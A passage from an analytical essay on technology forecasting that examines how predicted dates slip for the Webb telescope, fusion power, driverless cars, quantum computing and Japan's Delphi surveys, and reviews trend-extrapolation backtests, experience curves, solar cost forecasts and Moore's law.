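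NASA's public date was also more a target than a forecast. In January 2020 the project was working towards March 2021 but gave itself only a 12% chance of making it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Government watchdog warns of another JWST launch delay* (2020). NASA usually chooses a date with a 70% chance, which would have been July 2021. The launch came five months after July, partly because of the pandemic, but a single miss is little evidence about the project's calibration.

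The size of the delay also depends on the starting date. GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021) put the December launch 90 months behind the original plan, meaning the one NASA adopted in 2009 for a launch in June 2014. Measured from the 2007 date, the telescope was about fourteen years late.

A reader of NASA Watch recalled a similar plot on a door at Berkeley's astronomy department shortly before the Hubble telescope launched. Its straight line also gave a date much later than the advertised one. In 2006, Berlin's new airport was due to open in 2011. By the end of 2017 the planned opening had moved to October 2020, a slip rate of about 0.8, and the airport did open that month. These examples include only finished projects, though, and a cancelled one would never have met its date.

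### Fusion power

A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be, the forecast date moves back one year every year, a slip rate of 1. Peter Turchi (2022), a physicist who has spent sixty years in the field, writes in *Fusion power's future* that after ten years of research the reactor was ten years away, after twenty years it was twenty years away, and after thirty it was thirty. If the research began in 1952, for example, the forecasts made in 1962, 1972 and 1982 would be for 1972, 1992 and 2012, a slip rate of 2.

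Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked the joke against 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022. They separated the first plant to supply a grid from the first commercial plant and fitted a curve to each set. Their curve for the first plant gives these dates:

| Year | Years away | Target date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
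| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

They concluded that the joke was technically wrong and that progress was speeding up. The curve fits better than a straight line, but it explains only a third of the variation in the estimates. Straight-line fits give slip rates of about 0.75 for the first plant and 0.57 for a commercial one, and neither differs from 1 by more than chance could explain.

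About a dozen of the 45 statements just repeat the joke, and Takeda and his coauthors entered the number in it as if it were an estimate. For example, they took a forecast of fifty years from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always fifty years away. The number in the joke was 25 or 30 years in 1986, fifty from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018. Without the jokes, the commercial estimates still rise and fall in much the same way. They range from 25 to 50 years in the 1990s and just before, from 20 to 86 years between 2003 and 2012, and from 8 to 30 years since 2016.

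When a forecast gives the number of years left instead of a date, slippage is easy to miss. In May 2026 Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that scientists now believe fusion is only 17.8 years away. He offered this as evidence of progress, but 17.8 years was the figure for 2022. Repeating it four years later moves the date from 2040 to 2044, a slip rate of 1 (one year of delay for each year that passes). A constant wait can still be rational, because if the chance of success in each coming year stays the same, the expected wait never gets shorter.

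Other dates from around the same time vary widely. The market-research firm IDTechEx reports that many leading start-ups aim to supply a grid by 2035. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that a system producing more energy than all its equipment consumes was likely within ten years. Tammy Ma, who directs the fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wouldn't choose between one decade and five. In December 2022, her laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel. But those lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

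ITER, an international experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, gives a cleaner series of forecasts than a collection of remarks because its dates all concern one machine with a fixed purpose. In 2010 its managers planned to begin running it on deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main experiments, in 2027. In 2016 they said 2035, and in 2024 they said 2039. The slip rate fell from 1.3 years of delay per year elapsed to 0.5. ITER will not supply electricity, so its dates can't be used to confirm the ones for power plants.

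### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said people could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. That gives a target date of 2017 at the latest. Whether he was right depends on what he meant:

| Milestone | When it happened | Signed date error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| The public rides in self-driving cars with a test driver on board | 2017 | 0 |
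| The public can hail a car with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | +3 |
| A family can buy a car that never needs a driver | not by January 2026 | at least +8 |

The first two events took place in and around Phoenix, where Google's sister company Waymo tested its taxis. Brooks points out that "self driving car" originally meant a car that a family could own and tell where to go, but now means a taxi service. People who predicted dates for the private car can therefore claim success with the taxis, although the car they described hasn't arrived.

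Carmakers have a poor record of meeting their own dates for self-driving cars. In December 2015 Elon Musk expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves completely in about two years, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. The forecast date moved back about three years in a little over three years, a slip rate of 0.9. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in service by 2021, and shut down its self-driving affiliate in 2022. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ran a service in San Francisco but suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. GM closed the business a year later.

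Brooks judged that by January 2026 Waymo was clearly in the lead, Amazon's Zoox was a very distant second, and Tesla's service was a façade. Even Waymo's cars need occasional help from people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some stopped and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests came in at once that replies were late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money. That rate would also be a better milestone than "driverless", because companies could measure it and, if they published the figures, forecasters could predict when it would reach a particular level.

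### Quantum computers

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that could break the encryption in everyday use, for example by factoring the 2,048-bit numbers behind some of it. Its forecast date can move because someone finds a method that needs fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring such a number would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take under a million qubits and less than a week, assuming the same hardware error rate.

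That is a twentyfold fall in the threshold, so reaching it takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 fewer doublings. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, the target date would be 8.6 years earlier. The two estimates are six years apart, so the slip rate would be about −1.4, even if the hardware had developed as expected. The two-year doubling time is only an assumption, and the quality of the qubits matters as much as their number.

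Brooks extrapolated from the size of the numbers that quantum computers have factored when he suggested that breaking encryption might take centuries. That record may be a poor guide, because a large calculation needs error correction, which combines many unreliable qubits into one reliable one. A machine too small for this can factor almost nothing, so the record could barely move for years and then jump once a machine is big enough to factor very large numbers. Brooks's doubt about error correction is a better argument. He does not expect engineers to invent a new method, test it fully and put it into large-scale production within ten years. But Gidney's cut came from better algorithms and better use of known error-correction methods, which need no new hardware.

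### Japan's repeated surveys

The Webb telescope, fusion and driverless cars are well known partly because they were late, so they are a biased sample. Japan's national Delphi surveys are a better one. About every five years since 1971, the organisers have asked experts when hundreds of technologies will arrive. They choose the topics before anyone knows the outcome, and repeat many of them from one survey to the next. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives the forecast dates for some of these repeated topics.

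| Milestone | Target dates, by year of survey | Slip rate, first to last | Outcome by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | 1977: 1993; 1982: 1999; 1987: 2002; 1992: 2007 | 0.9 | not realised |
| City-wide traffic control | 1971: 1983; 1977: 1996; 1982: 1997; 1987: 1998; 1992: 2003 | 1.0 | only the 1982 version, partly |
| National emergency medical network | 1971: 1986; 1977: 1990; 1982: 1997 | 1.0 | largely realised |
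| Large amorphous silicon solar cells above 20% efficiency | 1987: 1998; 1992: 2004 | 1.2 | not realised |
| Cloning animals from body cells | 1971: 2000; 1997: 2015 | 0.6 | realised |

The emergency network had a slip rate of 1 for eleven years, but Japan still built most of it. The experts had just moved their forecast date for cloning to 2015 when scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Anyone who took the receding date to mean that cloning was far off would have been wrong by almost two decades.

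The small movements in the table may mean very little. For cancer, the organisers put the same question to a medical panel and a life-science panel, and the two answers were three or four years apart each time. The table uses the earlier answer. Repeating the question also changes the dates, even when the technology has become no harder. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the forecast dates for about 20% of topics were two or three years later in the second round than in the first.

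Repeated topics are also a biased sample, because organisers have little reason to ask again about something that already exists. Milestones that arrive early therefore tend to get only one forecast date, while late ones get four or five. Topics also disappear when they go out of fashion. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all twelve surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence and found 14 in 1992, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. An unselected sample therefore has to include every topic, even those that appeared only once.

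On that basis the record looks much better. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), reports that twenty years after each of the first five surveys, judges found that between 64% and 84% of its topics had come true at least partly. The institute's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a later check of 1,596 topics mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, puts the share at about 70%.

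Many of the forecasts counted as coming true "at least partly" came true only partly. The share that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. The institute notes that later surveys asked more about scientific understanding and widespread use, and that widespread use is often rated "partly" because it is hard to judge. The judges often couldn't say exactly when something had happened, so they did not compare expected years with actual ones, and nobody can calculate an average date error for the whole collection.

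Predicted dates do not always recede. In each survey, 20 to 30% of the topics that experts had placed beyond the twenty-year check had at least partly come true by the time of the check. In the fifth survey's life-science section, 29 of the 46 topics with dates after 2010 had done so by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two had. Yokoo also found that the share of topics that hadn't come true, 30%, did not shrink as the years went by. Many of those milestones had probably become obsolete or were beyond anyone's reach for decades, rather than just being late.

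### Why dates slip

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published an experiment with 37 students finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would submit, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible.

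| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 |
| Prediction | 33.9 |
| Worst case | 48.6 |
| Actual | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. In further experiments, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and rarely about how long earlier work had taken. Other people who predicted for them tended to overestimate how long they would take.

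The students predicted 61% of the time they actually took. Suppose a forecaster always makes the same error, giving 61% of the time that is really left. Each year that passes takes a year off the true wait but only 0.61 years off the stated one, so the target date moves 0.39 years later. A constant planning fallacy of this size therefore produces a slip rate of about 0.4. Webb's 0.67 would require a larger error, with estimates at a third of the true wait. No constant error can produce a lasting slip rate of 1 or more, because the stated wait would still shrink as the work got done. At that rate, either the work wasn't getting done, there was more of it than before, or the forecasters were getting more optimistic.

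If the planning fallacy is to blame for missed dates, people with no stake in a project should give later dates than the people working on it. For fusion, there is some evidence against this. Takeda asked 4,000 members of the Japanese public when fusion would first generate electricity, and the most common answer, from 27%, was within ten years, sooner than his estimate for scientists. The public may be repeating what companies announce, so independent engineers would make a better comparison.

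Funding gives forecasters a reason to name early dates that they don't believe, since investors are attracted by a promise of power in 2035 but not in 2070. Telling this apart from honest optimism requires knowing what the forecasters think in private. Webb's 12% is rare evidence of this kind. It shows that managers knew their date was unlikely, though they may have kept it to put pressure on the contractor rather than to win money. Fusion companies mostly name the 2030s, while Europe's public programme expects its demonstration plant to start in the 2050s. The need to attract investors would explain the gap, but so would designs that are smaller and quicker to build. Checking whether a company's date moves before a funding round or after a technical result would help distinguish these explanations.

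Forecasters can also estimate the work correctly but miss the date because they expected more funding. A 1976 US government plan set out five levels of spending on fusion. It projected a demonstration plant around 1990 at the highest level and none at the lowest. Actual budgets soon fell below the lowest level. Romero Talamás mainly blames poor funding, and adds that researchers who left when money was short often did not come back. If he is right, progress should look roughly on schedule when plotted against money spent instead of time. Webb fails this test because its cost nearly doubled after 2009 and it was still more than seven years late. A smaller total budget than planned therefore can't explain its delay, although Congress and NASA may have provided the money at the wrong times.

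The judges of the Japanese surveys recorded why topics had failed. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and in medicine they accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and space. In communications, a different technology had often done the job first. These reasons are experts' opinions after the event, and specialists might be reluctant to say that their own field had promised too much.

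What counts as the milestone sometimes changes between forecasts. In the Japanese survey of 1971, it was a solar cell material with an efficiency above 20%, and researchers produced one. The 1977 survey specified the same efficiency at a thousandth of the price, and the surveys of 1987 and 1992 specified it in large sheets of amorphous silicon, which is cheap but inefficient. A reader who misses these changes could think the forecast date for the same solar cell slipped from 1984 to 2004. Scoring every later year against the oldest wording reveals such changes. By that standard, solar cells have reached their milestone, but fusion has not because nobody has yet sent fusion power to a grid. Driverless cars have reached theirs only if a taxi counts in place of a car that a family owns.

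## Tests of trend extrapolation on past data

Researchers can score cost forecasts with little argument over what happened, because "dollars per watt" means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1980, whereas the meaning of "driverless car" has changed. They can also test a forecasting method on old data, which gives them thousands of forecasts to score.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond of the University of Oxford tested trend extrapolation on past data. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and made forecasts for the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

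### How the backtest works

Farmer and Lafond assumed that the natural logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock**

With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation *K* that differs between technologies.

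Shocks are permanent in the random walk model, so if a shortage raises a product's cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. Forecasters more often fit a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which amounts to assuming that the cost will soon return to the line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

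For each technology, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a starting year and ignore all later data.
2. Estimate the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes in log cost.
3. Multiply the drift by the horizon, τ years, and add the result to the log cost in the starting year.
4. Compare this forecast with the log cost τ years later.

Farmer and Lafond repeated this for every possible starting year and every horizon up to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. They set *m* to five, so each forecast used only six years of data. They chose such a short history because many of the series are short, and a longer one would have left too few years to test.

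### How wrong a forecast should be

If the model is right, the error in log cost has a predictable size:

**expected squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)**

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance *K*², so their total variance after τ years is *K*²τ. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The second term, τ²/*m*, comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging *m* noisy yearly changes, and this average has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same misjudged drift applies to every year of the forecast, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history, and over longer horizons the misjudged drift contributes more error than the shocks.

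As an invented example, suppose a battery cost $739 in 1980 and $100 in 2000, with a *K* of 0.10. The natural logarithm of the cost fell by 2.0 in twenty years, so the estimated drift is −0.10 a year. Treating *K* as known, the forecasts from 2000 are:

| Horizon τ, in years | τ²/*m* | Median forecast | 95% range | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | $61 | $37 to $99 | 2.5 |
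| 10 | 5 | $37 | $17 to $79 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 20 | $14 | $4 to $47 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 80 | $1.80 | $0.20 to $16 | 11 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the error divided by the drift. A forecaster in 2000 would predict that the battery would reach $14 in 2020, but should expect to be wrong by about six years in either direction, even if the trend doesn't change.

The shocks in the example are as large as the drift, which is realistic. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a *K* of 0.83, while the cost of neoprene rubber had a drift of −0.02 and a *K* of 0.02. A forecast of the cost of sequencing is therefore far less certain than one for rubber. But in both cases a typical shock equals about a year of progress, so a forecaster can predict about equally well when either will reach a given cost.

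### What Farmer and Lafond found

The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The best-fitting explanation is that shocks tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this persistence, and the model then matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to 20 years.

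They set that parameter to 0.63 to make the errors match. When they instead averaged estimates from the individual technologies, they got about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected. They therefore fitted the overall size of the errors rather than predicting it. How the errors grow with the horizon is better evidence for the model, because one parameter could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons.

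Individual forecasts were often poor. For a technology with a *K* of 0.10, the full model implies that a twenty-year forecast from six years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly four. The errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to an *m* of 16, roughly as expected if each technology's drift were constant. If rates of progress often shifted, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

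Up to 11 years ahead, forecasts were about as likely to be too high as too low. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

### The forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond then made a real forecast, for the price of solar panels (or modules). In 2013 dollars, the price had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. From 33 years of changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. Their formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt:

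| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | about $0.23 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | about $0.07 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | |

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the 2023 price as $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. For 2025, TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* gives an average spot price of $0.09 per watt, not adjusted for inflation. The two series measure slightly different things, so the fall in price from 2023 to 2025 is approximate.

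The forecast was close in 2023. The 2025 price was within the forecast range but near the bottom, and the forecast probability of a price that low was only about 5%. Some of the drop may be temporary, because manufacturers had built too many factories and competition between them pushed prices down sharply in 2024. In Europe, prices for several types of panel rose above €0.10 per watt in February 2026, according to PV Tech's *European solar module prices tick above €0.1/Wp as buyer optimism remains high* (2026).

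A price inside the 95% range is weak evidence for the method, because the range for 2025 runs from $0.05 to $1.23, a factor of about 25. Farmer and Lafond also gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The median is more informative. They calculated an even chance that, by 2024, panels would be cheaper than a rival whose price stayed at a third of the 2013 panel price, or $0.27. Panels had reached that price by 2023 at the latest.

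### Time or production?

An experience curve relates a product's cost to its cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied aircraft production and proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, that percentage is about 23%. If cumulative production drives costs, time matters only because factories keep producing, and a forecaster who knows how much they will produce should predict costs more accurately than one who knows only the date.

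In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran a similar backtest on 51 technologies. They based the experience-curve forecasts on actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would not have had. Even with this advantage, these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

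This happens because cumulative production itself tends to grow exponentially. If log cost falls by ω for each unit rise in the log of cumulative production, and that log rises by *r* a year, then log cost falls by ω × *r* a year. For solar panels, ω is 0.38 and *r* is 0.318:

**0.38 × 0.318 ≈ 0.121**

Lafond and colleagues measured the drift directly, from a longer series than Farmer and Lafond used, and also found about −0.121. Production fluctuates from year to year, but cumulative production smooths out most of the fluctuations. When production grows by an average of 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of yearly production. That leaves very little variation for telling the two methods apart.

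Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, and a formula based on exponential improvement over time did almost as well. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation selected from 5,498 search results and noted that the field has no generally accepted best method.

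The difference between an experience curve and a pure time trend would matter if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. If costs follow an experience curve, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under a pure time trend its purchases would have no effect on cost. The backtests can't show which is right, because falling costs may also increase production by raising sales.

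### Experts and models on the same questions

In mixed collections of old forecasts, trend methods scored higher than experts, but the experts had usually answered different questions. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* by comparing the two on the same energy technologies.

One study compared expert and model forecasts of technology costs with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from surveys in which experts had given ranges for future costs. The model forecasts used experience curves and exponential trends, starting from various past years. For the six technologies with both kinds of forecast, the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it.

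But for almost every technology, both the experts and the models predicted less progress than occurred. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which no extrapolation from earlier data would have captured. The models did better partly because their ranges were wider. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, covering ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

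The six technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent. A subsidy for clean energy can make several of them cheaper at once, much as one obstacle could have made every forecast of a molecular assembler too early. The CMCC team also cautions in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it studied one particular period. None of its comparisons looked more than ten years ahead, so they provide little evidence about the thirty-year forecasts that go most badly wrong.

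Experts may have been reluctant to state the trend even when they knew it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that fast. Wind experts lowered their forecasts quickly once costs fell. In the 2020 survey behind *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, they expected future costs about half as high as experts had predicted five years earlier.

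Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear power was getting more expensive, while the technology that experts had been too pessimistic about was getting cheaper. In both cases, they would have done better to give the recent trend more weight.

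### When caution was the mistake

Official solar forecasts are the clearest case of forecasters trusting a trend too little. Many came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a 2022 paper by Rupert Way and others, these models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020. The actual rate was about 15%. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% at the projected rate and 80% at the actual rate. Modellers also assumed minimum costs for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

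Newer scenarios are better but still tend to be pessimistic. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios from 13 models with their own forecasts, and for solar power over 85% of the scenarios had costs above the median of those forecasts. Several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Much of the gap in costs came from old data, and when they corrected the starting costs, most of the scenarios agreed with the median. If costs fall 12% a year, a three-year-old price is more than 40% too high. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many current projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

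Forecasts of how much solar power people would build are a more complicated case. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published an optimistic scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond compared it with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use grew by 2.6% a year. At those rates, solar energy would reach 20% of the total in

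**ln(20 / 0.22) / ln(1.425 / 1.026) ≈ 13.7 years**

which meant 2027. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of electricity, or roughly 3% of all energy. The extrapolation gives about 8% of all energy for that year, nearly three times too much, and 2027 will be a miss. The agency's scenario looks worse. To take until 2050 to get from 7% to 16%, solar power's share of electricity would have to grow by only about 3% a year. In 2025 alone, the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity, as the International Renewable Energy Agency reports in *Renewable power generation costs 2025*.

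So the exponential trend was too optimistic about growth, and the official scenario was far too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. Production growth must eventually slow, because a technology can't supply more energy than people use. It can also falter well before then. The research firm BloombergNEF described an "unprecedented slump" in the global solar market in 2026, according to PV Tech.

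Forecasters can allow for this by fitting an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) backtested one such curve on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at only 5% of its final level. The researchers' median forecast for solar power in 2050 is 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today, with a 90% range of 18 to 290 trillion. Even the most ambitious official scenarios look too low to them.

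### What the data leave out

All 120 of those technologies matured, so the sample contains none that stalled. The accuracy that Wagenvoort and colleagues report is therefore for technologies that complete an S-curve. A forecaster looking at a young technology can't be sure whether it will grow twentyfold or stall where it is.

The cost data have the same weakness. Farmer and Lafond used whatever series they could find, mostly from earlier studies of falling costs, and much of the data on chemicals comes from a single consulting firm's book published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias". Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, such as crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from the complete series, including years their imaginary forecaster could not yet have seen.

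It is hard to tell how much this makes the method look better than it is. Someone extrapolating the rising cost of nuclear electricity would have forecast further rises, and might well have been right, so leaving it out does not necessarily make the errors look smaller, though it does make steady improvement look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after randomly deleting half of their technologies, but that check can't correct for technologies that nobody recorded, such as products that failed before anyone sold them in quantity and so left no prices.

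Trends also change, sometimes with warning signs. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building a wind farm into the turbine and everything else, including installation. Turbine costs have fallen by 4% a year, but the other costs have not fallen. The total falls by about 2.7% a year when turbines make up two thirds of it, but by only 2% when they make up half. The fall in total cost therefore slows even if turbines keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Bigger turbines seem to be part of the reason, since they make power cheaper but are harder to install.

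For solar farms, the cost of panels and the other costs have both fallen by 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while wind will cost $43 and eventually level off near $35. They tested the wind forecast by leaving out recent years of data and predicting them, and the results were good. But the International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average for onshore wind in 2025 at $33, which is below that predicted floor. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the agency's average gives more weight to the countries that build the most, above all China, where turbines are cheap. Solar costs have fallen below many predicted floors, so this floor for wind also deserves some doubt.

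Progress can also become faster than the past trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of the cost of reaching orbit, used a statistical test and found that from about 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling of the total payload launched. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic. Forecasts also depend on the structure of the model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, several defensible versions of the experience curve give very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. The versions differ, for example, in whether experience from production in one country lowers costs at factories in another.

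All these tests concern things people could already buy, which is their most important limit for dated milestones. Solar panels already worked in 1956 but were expensive. The tests can show how well someone might predict when a panel will cost $0.27, but not how well they might predict when a machine that has never worked will start working. A molecular assembler, for example, has no past prices from which to estimate a drift, and its cumulative production is zero.

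*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for forecasting technologies with little history. They asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing, then used the ratings to choose a learning rate from those of similar technologies. In a check against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Experts seem to be better at judging a design than at predicting its price, but they need a design detailed enough to rate.

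## Measured trends in computing and in nanoscale fabrication

Computing has one of the longest records of measured improvement of any technology. Albright thought such trends explained why 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication in his collection came true. Molecular assemblers have no comparable record, so people who wanted to predict when they would arrive sometimes used computing's record instead.

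### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them but also makes a fault more likely, so at any time the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling every year, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

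The most complex chip Gordon Moore could find in 1975 had about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast in 1965. At one doubling a year, that is an error of one year in a ten-year forecast. He had based the forecast on only six years of data.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the growth in components per chip since 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had let designers fit about 32 times as many components into the same space, which together account for a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Little wasted space was left, so Moore predicted that growth would slow to one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

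It slowed immediately. Moore explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that he had allowed five more years of fast growth because he knew Intel was preparing two larger memory chips. Radiation from packaging materials turned out to corrupt that kind of memory, and Intel never sold them. He would have done better to rely on his own calculation. If chip area and finer lines had been the only drivers, the doubling time would have been

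**16 / log₂(640) ≈ 1.7 years**

The 64-megabit memory chip that Moore expected in 1995 was 11 doublings beyond the chip of 1975, an average of one doubling every 1.8 years over 20 years.

Moore's revised forecast was still holding up well when he checked it again in 2005, according to *Moore on Moore* in The Chip Letter. Progress has run slightly below the predicted pace since about 2010, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, and in 2022 the heads of Nvidia and Intel disagreed about whether the law was dead.

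### What slowed down

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, had almost stopped rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reports that clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 gigahertz by 2010. His forecast was well below the trend, which would have taken Intel's fastest Pentium 4 from 1.5 gigahertz in April 2001 to 96 by April 2010, after six doublings. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and ten years later no standard commercial processor had reached twice that speed.

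The obstacle was heat. For decades, engineers had been able to lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so each square millimetre of chip used about the same power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, partly because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. HPCwire quotes the computer scientist Tom Conte as saying that since then the industry had been getting more transistors but "they're really not all that much better". Fred Pollack, the head of Intel's microprocessor research, had warned of the problem in 1999 with a chart comparing the heat from each square centimetre of a processor with that from a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

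A forecast can be right about one trend and wrong about another in the same machine. Intel projected in *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) that the microprocessor of 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at over 10 gigahertz. Its ordinary desktop chips in 2011 had about a billion transistors but ran at less than 4 gigahertz. The random-walk model used in backtests would not have helped, because it assumes a constant average rate of progress.

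It is harder to say when the cost of a transistor stopped falling so quickly, because chipmakers keep their costs private. Moore estimated in 1995 that it had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960. Over roughly the same period, the price of a typical machine in a chip factory had risen from $12,000 to nearly $12 million. Semiconductor Digest dates the slowdown to double patterning, in which a factory prints one layer in two passes because a single pass can't put the lines close enough together. The extra pass offsets some of the saving from smaller transistors.

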